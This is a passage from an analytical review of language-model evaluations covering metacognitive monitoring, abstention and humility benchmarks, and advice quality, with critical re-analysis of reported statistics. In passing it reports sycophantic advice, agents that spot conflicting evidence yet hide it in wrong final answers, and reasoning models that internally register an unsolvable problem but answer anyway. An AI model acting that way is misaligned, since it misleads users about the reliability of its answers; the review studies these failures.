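Five models, four of them versions of Google's Gemini, kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers, although it got every question right on four of the tasks. Eight models had average gaps above 15 points. Cacioli left R1 out of the rankings and described the order by accuracy and the order by gap as "approximately inverted". Here are eight of the models:

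| Model | Accuracy rank | Gap rank | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 1 | 9 | 14.6 |
| Qwen 80B Think | 4 | 18 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 19 | -1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 1 | 39.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 2 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 17 | 8 | 21.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18 | 17 | 5.1 |

The data show no clear relation in either direction, so "inverted" is wrong, or at least much too strong. A full inversion would be a rank correlation of -1, and for the twelve models that Cacioli lists it is -0.19. He also reports a correlation of 0.16 between accuracy and average gap. With 20 models, the 95% interval for that figure is about -0.30 to 0.56.

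### What few errors do to the gap

Accurate models make few errors, and the first half of the gap is calculated only from errors, so a single answer can change it a lot. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had its widest gap, 93 points, on the task about magnitudes, where it got 97.7% of 88 questions right. It gave only two wrong answers and must have withdrawn both. If it had kept one of them, its gap on the task would have been 43 points, its average over the five tasks would have dropped from 39.4 to 29.4, and it would have ranked fourth instead of first.

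Claude Opus 4.6 made no errors on that task, so its gap can't be measured there. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026), a small single-author pilot, had the same problem with GPT-5.5, which diagnosed all 108 scored cases correctly and so has an undefined AUC. For GPT-4.1 nano, Nazzal estimated a d′ of 3.46 and a meta-d′ of only 1.07, but the estimate rests on seven errors.

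When a model makes few errors, its gap is noisy, but noise alone moves a model up the ranking as often as down. A bias against accurate models has to come from which questions they still get wrong. The Battery's task on invented words contains six trick questions, and 17 of the 20 models got all six wrong and kept and bet on every answer. Based on the published accuracies, the other three were DeepSeek R1 and two Gemini models. GLM-5 made exactly six errors on this task, so those errors were the six trick questions. The most accurate model in the ranking therefore had no chance to show that it could catch an ordinary mistake. GPT-5.4 nano made 28 errors on the same task, 22 of them on other questions.

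This selection can create a spurious inverse relation. Suppose two models both withdraw 60% of their ordinary errors, 5% of their right answers and none of their wrong answers to trick questions. The model with 28 errors has a gap of about 42 points, and the one with six errors has a gap of -5.

The Gemini models need another explanation, since they kept nearly all their answers. A gap near zero may mean that a model's confidence is uninformative, or that the model withdraws almost all or almost none of its answers. If the internal signal is on average one standard deviation higher for right answers than for wrong ones, a model that withdraws 31% of its right answers will withdraw 69% of its wrong ones, a gap of 38 points. With the same signal but a threshold so low that the model withdraws only 1% of its right answers, the gap shrinks to 8 points. The gap therefore depends both on how well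 a model separates right answers from wrong ones and on how willing it is to withdraw answers. Cacioli accepts that it may measure response style as much as monitoring.

### Size and asking for help

Cacioli also compared sizes within three model families. On the true-or-false task, the gap fell with size in Qwen, rose in GPT-5.4 and hardly changed in Gemma. He concluded that no single scaling law applies. The averages over all five tasks look different:

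| Family, smallest to largest | Gap on the true-or-false task | Average gap over five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen: 80B, 235B, 480B | 30.1, 21.8, 11.2 | 29.5, 23.1, 31.2 |
| GPT-5.4: nano, mini, full | 17.1, 22.4, 27.7 | 5.1, 23.0, 27.9 |
| Gemma: 1B, 12B, 27B | 18.3, 18.3, 16.7 | 1B not given, 21.0, 10.9 |

Only the GPT-5.4 trend appears in both columns. The decline in Qwen does not, and it was already doubtful because the largest Qwen is a coding model, so it differs from the others in more than size. If a model gets 20 of the 90 true-or-false items wrong, chance alone will typically move its gap by about 10 points, as much as most of the differences between models of neighbouring sizes.

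The sixth task tests whether models seek help before answering. A direct answer earns full credit if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. Asking for a hint halves the credit, and declining earns a quarter. Across the 20 models, the share of direct answers correlated at 0.17 with the withdrawal gap (95% interval -0.29 to 0.57). Cacioli takes this correlation, along with contrasts between individual models, as a sign that judging answers afterwards and regulating effort beforehand are separate skills. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, had the widest gap but answered 98.6% of the questions directly.

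The payoffs favor a direct answer whenever the model is more likely than not to be right. Sonnet scored 0.91 on the task, so answering nearly everything directly was sensible. The share of direct answers measures how often a model asks for help, but not whether it asks on the questions where it needs help. A correlation of 0.17 with that share is therefore weak evidence about whether the two skills go together.

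### An inverse relation that disappeared

Cacioli supports the inverted ranking with his earlier signal-detection study, which used different models and a different method and found a perfect inverse relation between accuracy and the usefulness of confidence. He withdrew that finding in July 2026.

The study put 8,000 factual questions to four open models, at seven settings of the randomness of their output, for 224,000 trials in all. Confidence was the average log-probability that the model assigned to the pieces of its answer. Cacioli then calculated how much of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right disappears once one knows the confidence, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). On these data this measure ranks the models in the same order as the AUC. The corrected results are:

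| Model | Accuracy, TriviaQA | AUC, TriviaQA | Uncertainty removed, TriviaQA | Uncertainty removed, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 47.8% | 0.847 | 0.300 | 0.145 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 56.0% | 0.792 | 0.206 | 0.085 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 58.4% | 0.833 | 0.263 | 0.157 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 62.7% | 0.760 | 0.151 | 0.108 |

The original inversion came largely from the program that marked the answers. It often rejected a right answer inside a longer sentence, and some models write longer sentences than others. People checked 1,200 answers and found that the program had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. After the correction, Mistral's accuracy rose by 13 points, and its confidence fell from first to third among the four models in how informative it was. The rank correlation between accuracy and the informativeness of confidence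 went from -1.00 to -0.80 on TriviaQA, and it is 0.00 on Natural Questions.

Even the correlation of -0.80 is weak evidence, because four models can appear in 24 different orders, and a third of these give a correlation of at least 0.80, positive or negative. The corrected program also still rejects some right answers, at rates that differ between models. The Battery paper, as of April 2026, still cites the withdrawn inversion as support, and Liu and colleagues' review of July 2026 repeats results from the first version.

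The study's comparison within each model is more informative. When Cacioli raised the randomness of the output, accuracy fell for all four models, but for three of them confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before. Accuracy can therefore change within a model without a similar change in sensitivity, at least under this manipulation. Sensitivity also had a clear practical effect. If Llama 3 base answers only the half of the questions it is most confident about, its accuracy rises from 47.8% to 74.0%. Gemma 2 gains less, from 62.7% to 80.1%.

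### One shared sense of difficulty

All these measures give a model a higher score if it expresses less confidence in its wrong answers. But a model could score well by recognizing questions that are hard for any language model, without any information about its own abilities. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026), of the company Pareto AI, tried to separate a model's ability to judge itself from its ability to recognize generally hard questions. They asked 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a yes-or-no question about each item in six benchmarks, such as whether the model could answer it without seeing a certain passage.

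Moran and Whiting's factor analysis reverses the usual layout, with questions as rows and models as columns, so each model has a loading that shows how closely its confidence follows a pattern common to all of them. Ordinary correlations would mislead here because they depend on how often each model says yes. If one model says yes to 90% of the questions and another to 50%, and the second never says yes where the first says no, they could be ranking the questions identically, yet their answers correlate at only 0.33. Moran and Whiting instead used tetrachoric correlations, which assume that each model has a continuous signal and says yes when the signal is above its own threshold, and estimate how strongly the signals correlate.

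A single factor explains about 55% of the variance in models' confidence on SQuAD, a reading benchmark, when the passages are removed so that it tests factual recall. When two models disagree, the one that says yes more often overall is nearly always the one that says yes. The models seem to rank the facts by difficulty in the same way and to differ mainly in their thresholds for saying yes. The pattern is weaker on MMLU-Pro and on legal questions. On mathematics and scientific coding, the models share no single factor, and the data violate the method's assumptions.

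Moran and Whiting tested for self-knowledge by comparing models in pairs. When one model says "I can" and the other says "I cannot", they checked whether the first also does better on that question. The average rank correlation is 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on a set of olympiad mathematics problems, and both correlations disappear when the two models in a pair have similar overall accuracy. Small values are partly expected with single yes-or-no answers, but Moran and Whiting also estimated the correlation for models that are just as well calibrated but don't share a sense of which questions are hard. On most benchmarks, this estimate is clearly higher than the observed correlation.

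The exception was MATH, a set of competition math problems, where the average correlation was 0.072 and persisted among equally accurate models. The correlation came from pairs of one reasoning model and one ordinary model. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often just solved it and reported the outcome.

Two of the supporting results are weaker than they look. In six of seven comparisons, the average judgment of all the models predicted a model's success better than the model's own judgment, sampled 20 times. But averaging over many models also cancels their individual errors, so the average could predict better even if each model had some private knowledge. On SQuAD, the correlation between how confident models are about a question and how well they do on it falls from 0.59 to 0.23 when Moran and Whiting leave out the questions on which nearly all models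 agree. But leaving out those questions cuts off both ends of the range, which lowers almost any correlation.

### What is left for a factor to pick up

The Battery seems to show large differences in self-monitoring, while Moran and Whiting find no self-knowledge specific to a particular model. These results are compatible, because a model can have a wide withdrawal gap just by withdrawing answers to questions that look hard. Cacioli also asks about an answer the model has already given, whereas Moran and Whiting ask mainly about questions it has not yet tried. They don't count solving the problem first as self-knowledge. That suits their purpose, but it excludes a lot for someone measuring judgment, since working through a problem is an obvious way to find out whether one can solve it. If reasoning models get their confidence this way, sensitivity may well rise with reasoning ability, but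 the evidence is mixed. Liu and colleagues describe a study of digit-manipulation tasks in which long reasoning improved performance but made self-assessment worse.

Models that share a sense of difficulty can still differ in sensitivity, since some may follow it closely and others hardly at all. The five models in *System Switch* show how widely sensitivity can vary among equally accurate models. Such differences could load on the general factor or on a separate dimension. Either way, the underlying skill would be judging a question's difficulty, which is closer to an ordinary ability than to self-knowledge.

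Thresholds are the better candidate for a propensity. In Moran and Whiting's data, a model that answers yes unusually often on one benchmark tends to do so on others, with a typical correlation of about 0.5, and models' average confidence is only weakly related to their average accuracy. The Gemini family is the most overconfident in their study and also keeps nearly all its answers in Cacioli's, although the two studies used different questions and formats. Having the same developer could explain this as easily as a trait could. Thresholds are also easy to change. When Servajean and Servajean described one of the two answers as risky, all three of their models became less likely to give it in most of the tests.

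Training can change sensitivity too. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), training aimed at self-knowledge raised the AUC to about 0.75 in models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters alike. Liu and colleagues report that earlier studies mostly found better metacognition in larger models, but from few data points and unrelated tasks. Larger models may have better sensitivity by default, but size may not limit what training can achieve, at least among small models.

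None of the three main studies correlates sensitivity with a capability score from other tests. They use accuracy on the same questions, so the same errors affect both measures. All 20 models in the Battery answered the same items, so researchers could use its existing data to test self-knowledge more directly, by checking whether a model's withdrawals predict its own errors better than those of an equally accurate model.

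## Humility: admitting ignorance and giving way to better evidence

Humility in a language model can mean abstention, which is declining to answer or saying that it does not know. It can also mean revising an answer when better evidence turns up, or at least telling the user that the sources conflict. A model could do one without the other, for example by declining to answer obscure questions but ignoring a document that contradicts what it learned in training.

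A fair test of humility needs some questions that the model should answer and some claims that it should stand by, because admitting ignorance and giving way to better evidence are both different from low confidence. A model that abstains from every question never makes a false claim, but nobody can learn from its abstentions which questions it could have answered. A model that drops its answer whenever something contradicts it isn't weighing evidence, and giving way to a user who offers no evidence is sycophancy.

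### How AA-Omniscience scores abstention

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, tested 36 models on 6,000 factual questions about law, health, business, software, science and the humanities. An automated system running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed ambiguous ones. Each has one short answer, such as the name of a court case. Models work without tools, and the prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another language model then marks each answer as correct (*c*), partly correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) or not attempted (*a*). The two main scores are:

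index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

On the index, a right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point, and an abstention or partly correct answer counts as zero. Answering therefore raises the score, on average, if the chance of being right is above 50%. The prompt doesn't include this threshold, so each model applies its own. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right.

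If accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, the two scores are related as follows:

index = 100 × (accuracy − hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy))

Here are four made-up models, each with 100 questions, whose guesses are always wrong:

| Behaviour | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Index | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows 60 answers, guesses at all the rest | 60 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 100% |
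| Knows 20 answers, guesses at a quarter of the rest | 20 | 20 | 60 | 0 | 25% |
| Knows 20 answers, guesses at all the rest | 20 | 80 | 0 | -60 | 100% |
| Abstains from everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

The model with the best index score never abstains, and ranks first because it answers the most questions correctly. The two models that answer 20 questions correctly differ by 60 points on the index, entirely because one abstains more often. The hallucination rate isolates this difference, but it also gives a perfect score to the model that abstains from every question.

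Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that always abstained would have ranked fourth of the 36 on the index in 2025. It would rank far lower now that the leaders score above 40. But a model can still get a low hallucination rate by abstaining. In September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. A model that small probably knows few of the answers and declines nearly all the other questions.

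The hallucination rate therefore measures how readily a model abstains, but not whether it abstains on the right questions. Measuring that would require knowing which of the declined questions the model would have answered correctly. AA-Omniscience does not provide this information, unlike tests in which the model answers first and can then withdraw its answer.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Real models differ widely on both scores. The figures in brackets are calculated from the other two with the formula above. The last two rows use version 1.1 of the benchmark, from October 2026, which has 3,000 questions and excludes earlier ones that had become too easy.

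| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | (-6) |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | (49%) | 4.8 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 39% | 81% | (-10) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 58% | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51% | 85% | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 88% | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | (49%) | 33 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | (59%) | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | (69%) | 46 |

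In scores reported by VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash have the same index because Gemini answers more questions correctly but also guesses more often. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model, but Gemini 4 Carbon has a better index because it abstains much more often when it lacks the answer.

A comparison of two Gemini versions best shows that a model's tendency to abstain can change a great deal while its knowledge stays about the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which led the index in March 2026 according to Artificial Analysis, has about as much knowledge as Gemini 3 Pro Preview, but its hallucination rate is roughly 40 points lower. This is what one would expect if developers can adjust how readily a model abstains.

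Jackson and colleagues conclude that general intelligence does not reliably predict either knowledge or a low hallucination rate. They base this on a plot of the AA-Omniscience index against the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time combined ten other ability benchmarks. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b score high on the Intelligence Index and low on AA-Omniscience. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, scores higher on AA-Omniscience than Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast, which are more capable overall.

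A few exceptions don't rule out a strong correlation. If two normally distributed scores correlate at 0.7, they still rank about a quarter of model pairs in opposite orders. Jackson and colleagues give no correlation coefficient, and the later leaderboards also show the comparison only as a chart.

Anyone calculating the coefficient today would first have to remove AA-Omniscience from the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% in the current version and the reversed hallucination rate a weight of 5%. The hallucination rate would also be a better choice than the AA-Omniscience index, which depends mostly on knowledge. For a model with 50% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate, raising accuracy by one point raises the index by 1.5, while lowering the hallucination rate by one point raises it by only 0.5.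 Knowledge could therefore account for much of the 0.69 loading that Zhu found for AA-Omniscience.

Among open models, accuracy on AA-Omniscience clearly rises with the number of parameters, but larger models do not consistently have lower hallucination rates. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), one type of hallucination falls from 54.75% in models of 8 to 32 billion parameters to 11.91% in larger commercial ones. However, that type mostly reflects whether a model recognises the person or thing in the question, so the improvement may come from knowing more rather than from admitting ignorance more readily.

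### Questions that nobody could answer

The questions in AA-Omniscience have known answers, whereas *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that have no definite answer as posed. One such question is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, or concern events after the model's training. The benchmark combines 20 datasets, which also contain answerable questions. Its main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. A small language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

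Model size made almost no difference to average abstention recall. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters did about as well as the version with 8 billion. But an average over 20 datasets can hide opposite trends. More accurate models abstained more often on mathematics problems with missing information and less often on questions whose answers had changed since training. Perhaps noticing a missing number takes mathematical skill, whereas a model that remembers more is more likely to give the outdated answer. Two abstention tests could therefore load on the general factor with opposite signs.

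Training for reasoning had a clearer effect. Kirichenko and colleagues compared each of two reasoning models with the ordinary model it was trained from, so size and initial training were the same within each pair. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, even on mathematics and science. When one of them, s1.1, was allowed to reason for longer, its accuracy rose and its abstention stayed level or fell. Two pairs are a small sample, but in a separate comparison of training stages, another model, Tülu 3, also abstained less after reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. A likely reason is that this training rewards right answers but not abstention.

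The reasoning models often seem to notice the problem. They expressed doubt more often in their written reasoning than in their final answers, and *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that such models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but do not say so in their answers. A system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's question) that described when to abstain made both types of model abstain more often, with little increase in needless abstentions. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) trains models with such an instruction by including a sentence in each prompt that indicates how much an abstention is worth.

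The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025, but newer studies mostly agree with its results. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave six models that can process images instructions that a robot could not sensibly carry out. The models abstained 41.3% of the time when the object was missing from the picture, but only 2.6% of the time when the instruction could refer to several objects. Within the GPT-5.4 family, size had little effect and more reasoning lowered abstention. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a wider gap between how well models answer and how well they abstain in reasoning models than in their ordinary counterparts. The gap could be wider because answers improved, so this result alone doesn't show that abstention got worse.

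*HalluWorld* (2026) suggests the opposite. On its tasks in a simulated computer terminal, reasoning models hallucinated 5.9% to 21.0% of the time, compared with 26.3% to 56.5% for ordinary models. However, the reasoning models could write up to 16,384 tokens (pieces of text) and the others only 256, so the comparison favours the reasoning models. Questions that tested how models handle uncertainty were also the hardest kind at every depth of reasoning.

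### Agents that find conflicting evidence

Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, studied the other kind of humility in five agents that could search and run code. Some tasks gave the agent a question and two passages with contradictory answers. The rest came from GAIA, MoNaCo and BrowseComp, three benchmarks that require long searches. For these, the researchers chose questions on which the model, without tools, gave a wrong answer and stood by it when asked again. They then scored three behaviours:

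- Identify: whether the agent recognises a specific conflict or gap while working. The score (F1) drops both for missed conflicts and for false alarms.
- Solve: how often an agent that has recognised a gap makes a new tool call, without repeating earlier ones, and then finishes the task.
- Escalate: how often the final message reports a specific conflict or alternative, among conflict tasks that the agent got wrong.

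Across combinations of agent and benchmark, escalation falls from about 38% where accuracy is low to under 10% where it is high. Solve also falls, and Identify shows no clear trend. In the most striking case, Claude Code running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 55.2% of the 116 conflict tasks on BrowseComp correctly and scored 90% on Identify, but did not escalate in any of its roughly 52 wrong answers. Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B, a much smaller model, got 8.3% right and escalated in 41.0% of its wrong answers.

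Accuracy on these search tasks is partly a measure of humility, because the model started with a wrong belief and had to give it up to reach the right answer. Claude Code did so in more than half of its BrowseComp tasks, but it was not candid about the tasks it failed. Giving way to evidence requires finding and understanding it, so this should improve with general ability, whereas reporting a conflict takes little skill once the agent has noticed it.

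The negative trend in escalation is weaker than it looks in the fitted curve, because the curve pools different benchmarks. Within GAIA, the rank correlation between accuracy and escalation is 0.2 for the five agents. On the tasks with two contradictory passages, it is -0.2 for four agents, all with accuracies between 3.0% and 6.5%. Some cells are also tiny. Claude Code's 50% escalation rate on GAIA, for example, is based on two answers. The curve gives more weight to larger cells, and Nemotron accounts for 940 of the 1,195 conflict tasks on BrowseComp, so one weak agent heavily influences the trend.

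The definition of escalation is also strict. A plain "I don't know" does not count, and neither does a general warning that the answer may be wrong. An agent that ends with only a name or number automatically fails, so the score depends partly on the style of the final message. The automatic judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 72% of 50 final answers, which were chosen to include difficult cases.

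Sun and colleagues then added a short paragraph to each agent's instructions, asking it to acknowledge conflicts and remaining uncertainty. The results on MoNaCo for four of the agents were:

| Language model in the agent | Accuracy, before and after | Escalation, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B | 30.2%, 11.1% | 38.8%, 38.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.9%, 25.9% | 16.7%, 44.9% |
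| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3%, 3.7% | 13.9%, 60.8% |
| GPT-5 | 30.1%, 23.2% | 1.6%, 60.7% |

Accuracy fell for all four models, although Sun and colleagues did not test whether the drops were larger than chance would produce. Nemotron's unchanged escalation rate may be a reporting error, since its rate on GAIA is also identical with and without the extra instructions. The order of the other three models still changes. GPT-5 escalated least by default, but with the extra instructions it escalated far more often than Qwen3.5-9B and about as often as Claude. Escalation's loading on the general factor could therefore change sign with the wording of the prompt, so researchers would have to measure escalation under several sets of instructions.

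## Advice quality

Tests of calibration and abstention compare a model's answers with known facts, but requests for advice usually have no agreed correct answer. Two sensible people can disagree about whether someone should leave a secure job. The results may take years to appear, and nobody sees how the alternative would have gone. Researchers therefore have people or language models judge the advice. These judges may prefer a reply because it is warm, long or neatly organised, even if following it would not help.

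### Why advice is hard to score

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, discuss the same difficulty for wisdom, which they describe as a set of strategies for problems that analysis can't settle, for example because the values at stake have no common scale or nobody can list the possible outcomes. Wise choices depend on context, so a test question needs as much detail as a real situation. Wisdom also lies in the reasoning, so a test has to score a model's reasoning as well as its recommendation.

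Johnson and colleagues find problems with both usual ways of building such a test. Tasks from psychology experiments mostly measure outcomes and provide little context, and models may have seen them in training. Experts can assess the reasoning, but someone has to turn their opinions into numbers before using them to rank models.

They suggest starting from tasks that psychologists use to measure wise reasoning in people. The participant reads about a social dilemma, or a choice between options that seem impossible to compare, and reflects on what should happen next. Raters score the reflection on criteria fixed in advance. Models would get new, more detailed versions of these tasks, and other models could do the scoring if their scores converge. One risk is that such a test, like ETHICS, would mostly measure whether a model knows what a good answer looks like.

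Even professional judges can disagree about advice quality. In *MindEval* (2025), four psychologists rated the same mental-health support conversations. On one scale, for communication quality, the rank correlations between pairs of psychologists ranged from -0.01 to 0.30. Language models can disagree just as much when they act as judges. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study in which their agreement on absolute scores was 0.042, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This disagreement adds noise to advice-quality scores, which lowers their loading on the general factor.

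### GPT-4o against GPT-5

*When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared everyday advice from GPT-4o and GPT-5, which was OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, in two studies with 161 and 49 raters. The first study used 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each post, the researchers took the top-rated human comment and another highly rated one, and had each model write a reply.

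Each rater read two posts and the four replies to each, without knowing who or what had written them. The raters scored every reply from 1 to 7 on six items:

- whether it is likely to be effective
- whether it is clear and thorough
- whether it is supportive and respectful
- whether it is tailored to the person
- whether it aims to please more than to give objective guidance
- whether the rater would seek advice from this source again

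They then ranked the four replies twice, first by overall quality and then by how much each would help over the next few months.

Both models beat the human comments in both rankings. GPT-4o also had better average ratings than GPT-5 on every item except the one about pleasing, which measures sycophancy. Kumar and colleagues conclude that progress on general benchmarks need not improve advice. But they call the gap between the two models slight, and their chart of it has no effect sizes or confidence intervals.

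The rankings do come with test statistics, which can be converted into standardised differences:

| Ranking | GPT-4o's lead over GPT-5, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Best overall | -0.04 | -0.19 to 0.12 |
| Most long-term benefit | 0.14 | -0.01 to 0.30 |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and the first is practically zero. When raters had to choose, they did not clearly prefer GPT-4o.

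The settings may also have favoured GPT-4o. Kumar and colleagues ran GPT-5 with its verbosity set to low, although one of the six items rewards thoroughness. They told both models to write a succinct comment without bullet points, but in one published example GPT-4o replied with a numbered list under bold headings. GPT-5 may have lost points if it followed the instructions more closely.

The second study suggests that raters prefer longer advice. GPT-5 edited the top human comments for 25 posts, either on its own or guided by the raters' suggestions from the first study. The unguided edits increased the average length from 113 words to 317, and raters ranked them best overall among four kinds of edited reply. The guided edits averaged 120 words and ranked last. The longer comments also had more content, such as a first step to try, so length may not be the only reason they ranked higher.

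The raters were teachers, personnel staff, fitness trainers, counsellors and people in similar jobs, recruited online based on their own descriptions of their work. Kumar and colleagues call them experts but concede that the term may not technically apply. The raters had experience giving advice, but nobody had checked how good their advice was.

Suppose, though, that GPT-4o really does give better advice. That would refute the claim that every more capable model is a better adviser. It would say much less about how strongly advice quality loads on the general factor, because, as with AA-Omniscience, a few reversals are compatible with a strong relation. This table gives the chance that the less capable of two models gives the better advice, assuming normally distributed scores:

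| Gap in capability | Advice loads at 0.7 | Advice loads at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 24% | 41% |
| Two standard deviations | 8% | 33% |

A reversal is therefore about two to four times as likely under the low loading as under the high one. That is some evidence for a low loading, but one pair of models is too few to estimate it. Kumar and colleagues also picked a pair for which a reversal already seemed likely. They included GPT-4o because many users had asked OpenAI to bring it back after the launch of GPT-5.

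### Whether preference votes measure advice

Data on people's preferences cover many more models. Ren and colleagues correlated their capability score with two preference measures. One was based on users' votes in Chatbot Arena. The other was MT-Bench, in which a language model scores 80 conversations in a way meant to match human preferences.

| Measure | Correlation with capability score | Correlation with training compute |
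|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.787 | 0.798 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.621 | 0.615 |

In these 2024 data, MT-Bench follows capability about as closely as GPQA does. The figure for Chatbot Arena is less certain because it covers at most 26 models, so its 95% interval is at least as wide as 0.31 to 0.81.

These correlations don't necessarily contradict Kumar and colleagues' conclusion, because preference votes don't specifically measure advice quality. Chatbot Arena users can ask about anything, and a vote on a piece of code counts as much as a vote on a personal dilemma. Ren and colleagues list, but don't rely on, the argument that preference benchmarks mostly capture work tasks such as code completion, summarising and copy editing. More capable models should win votes on such tasks because they do them better.

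A Basque version of the arena shows that how closely rankings match benchmark scores depends on what users ask for. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), the Basque arena's rankings correlated at more than 0.80 with average scores on Basque benchmarks. Their correlation with English benchmarks was positive but not significant, and on average they did not correlate with Spanish benchmarks. The votes apparently reflected how well each model handled Basque.

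Even votes on personal questions would be an imperfect measure of advice quality, because people vote before trying the advice. They may also like a reply they can see is flattering. In a small follow-up, three of Kumar's co-authors rated replies to 20 newer posts. They scored GPT-4o higher than the top human comments both for aiming to please (5.0 against 3.5) and for being a source they would return to (6.3 against 4.7).

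### Scoring advice against expert checklists

Another approach is to have experts write a checklist of what good advice on each question should contain before anyone scores the replies. Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues (2026) did this in *HelpBench* for 450 questions about digital privacy, safety and security, adapted from Reddit posts. Typical questions are how to recover a lost account, or whether an abuser could track someone through a device. Each checklist awards points for including important facts and for leaving out harmful or mistaken claims. It also covers delivery, for example whether the reply gives more information or steps than the question calls for.

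The researchers tested 18 models, with five replies to each question. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the replies, and its scores correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on factual points and 0.78 on delivery. The average score was 82%. Among the best models from each of seven families, scores ranged only from 80% to 87%.

Newer versions were hardly better than older ones in the same family. Scores changed by -3 to +2 percentage points from one version to the next, except for Qwen, which improved by 16. Model size also made little difference. Because these results cover several developers, they support Kumar and colleagues' conclusion better than that team's own comparison does. But Meiklejohn and colleagues do not report a correlation with a capability score, and a narrow range of scores leaves little variation for capability to explain.

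The separate parts of the score are more informative:

| Model | Overall score | Important facts included | Mistaken or harmful points included | Delivery faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.0 | 87% | 85% | 7% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% | 87% | 8% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 85% | 8% | 32% |
| Grok 4 | 83% | 89% | 9% | 34% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80% | 79% | 13% | 29% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 83% | 88% | 7% | 34% |
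| Qwen 3 | 67% | 83% | 12% | 86% |

Qwen's large improvement came mainly from delivery. The older version already included 83% of the important facts but buried them among too many details or steps. Across all 18 models, the share of important facts included has a rank correlation of only 0.20 with delivery faults, so models that include more of the facts are no better at keeping to the point. The loading of an overall advice score on the general factor will therefore depend on how many checklist points go to each. A long reply that Kumar's raters might have rewarded would lose points on this checklist.

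Nearly all the models shared some failures. When asked how to remove spyware that an abusive partner had installed, most gave technical instructions without warning that removing it suddenly could provoke violence. On 7% of the questions, all 18 models averaged below 65%. Such questions reveal a serious weakness but do little to separate strong models from weak ones.

Medical advice allows a more exact checklist. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) uses 100 cases built from real requests that doctors sent to specialists. It lists the actions a doctor might take in each case, 4,249 across all cases, and three physicians rated every action from 1 to 9. A rating of 1 means taking the action could cause severe harm, and 9 means omitting it could. In one case, a cancer patient has had a severe reaction to an infusion but wants to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling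 the next dose, while Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead with precautions, partly because the patient wanted to continue.

This method largely solves the problem of disagreement between judges. An automatic grader checks which of the listed actions a reply recommends, and it agrees with physicians at 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.78 among the physicians themselves. However, the method only suits advice that divides into separate actions, which excludes many personal dilemmas.

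Across the main set of 20 language models and four clinical tools, advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The clinical tools, which look up medical references before answering, did better than the general models.

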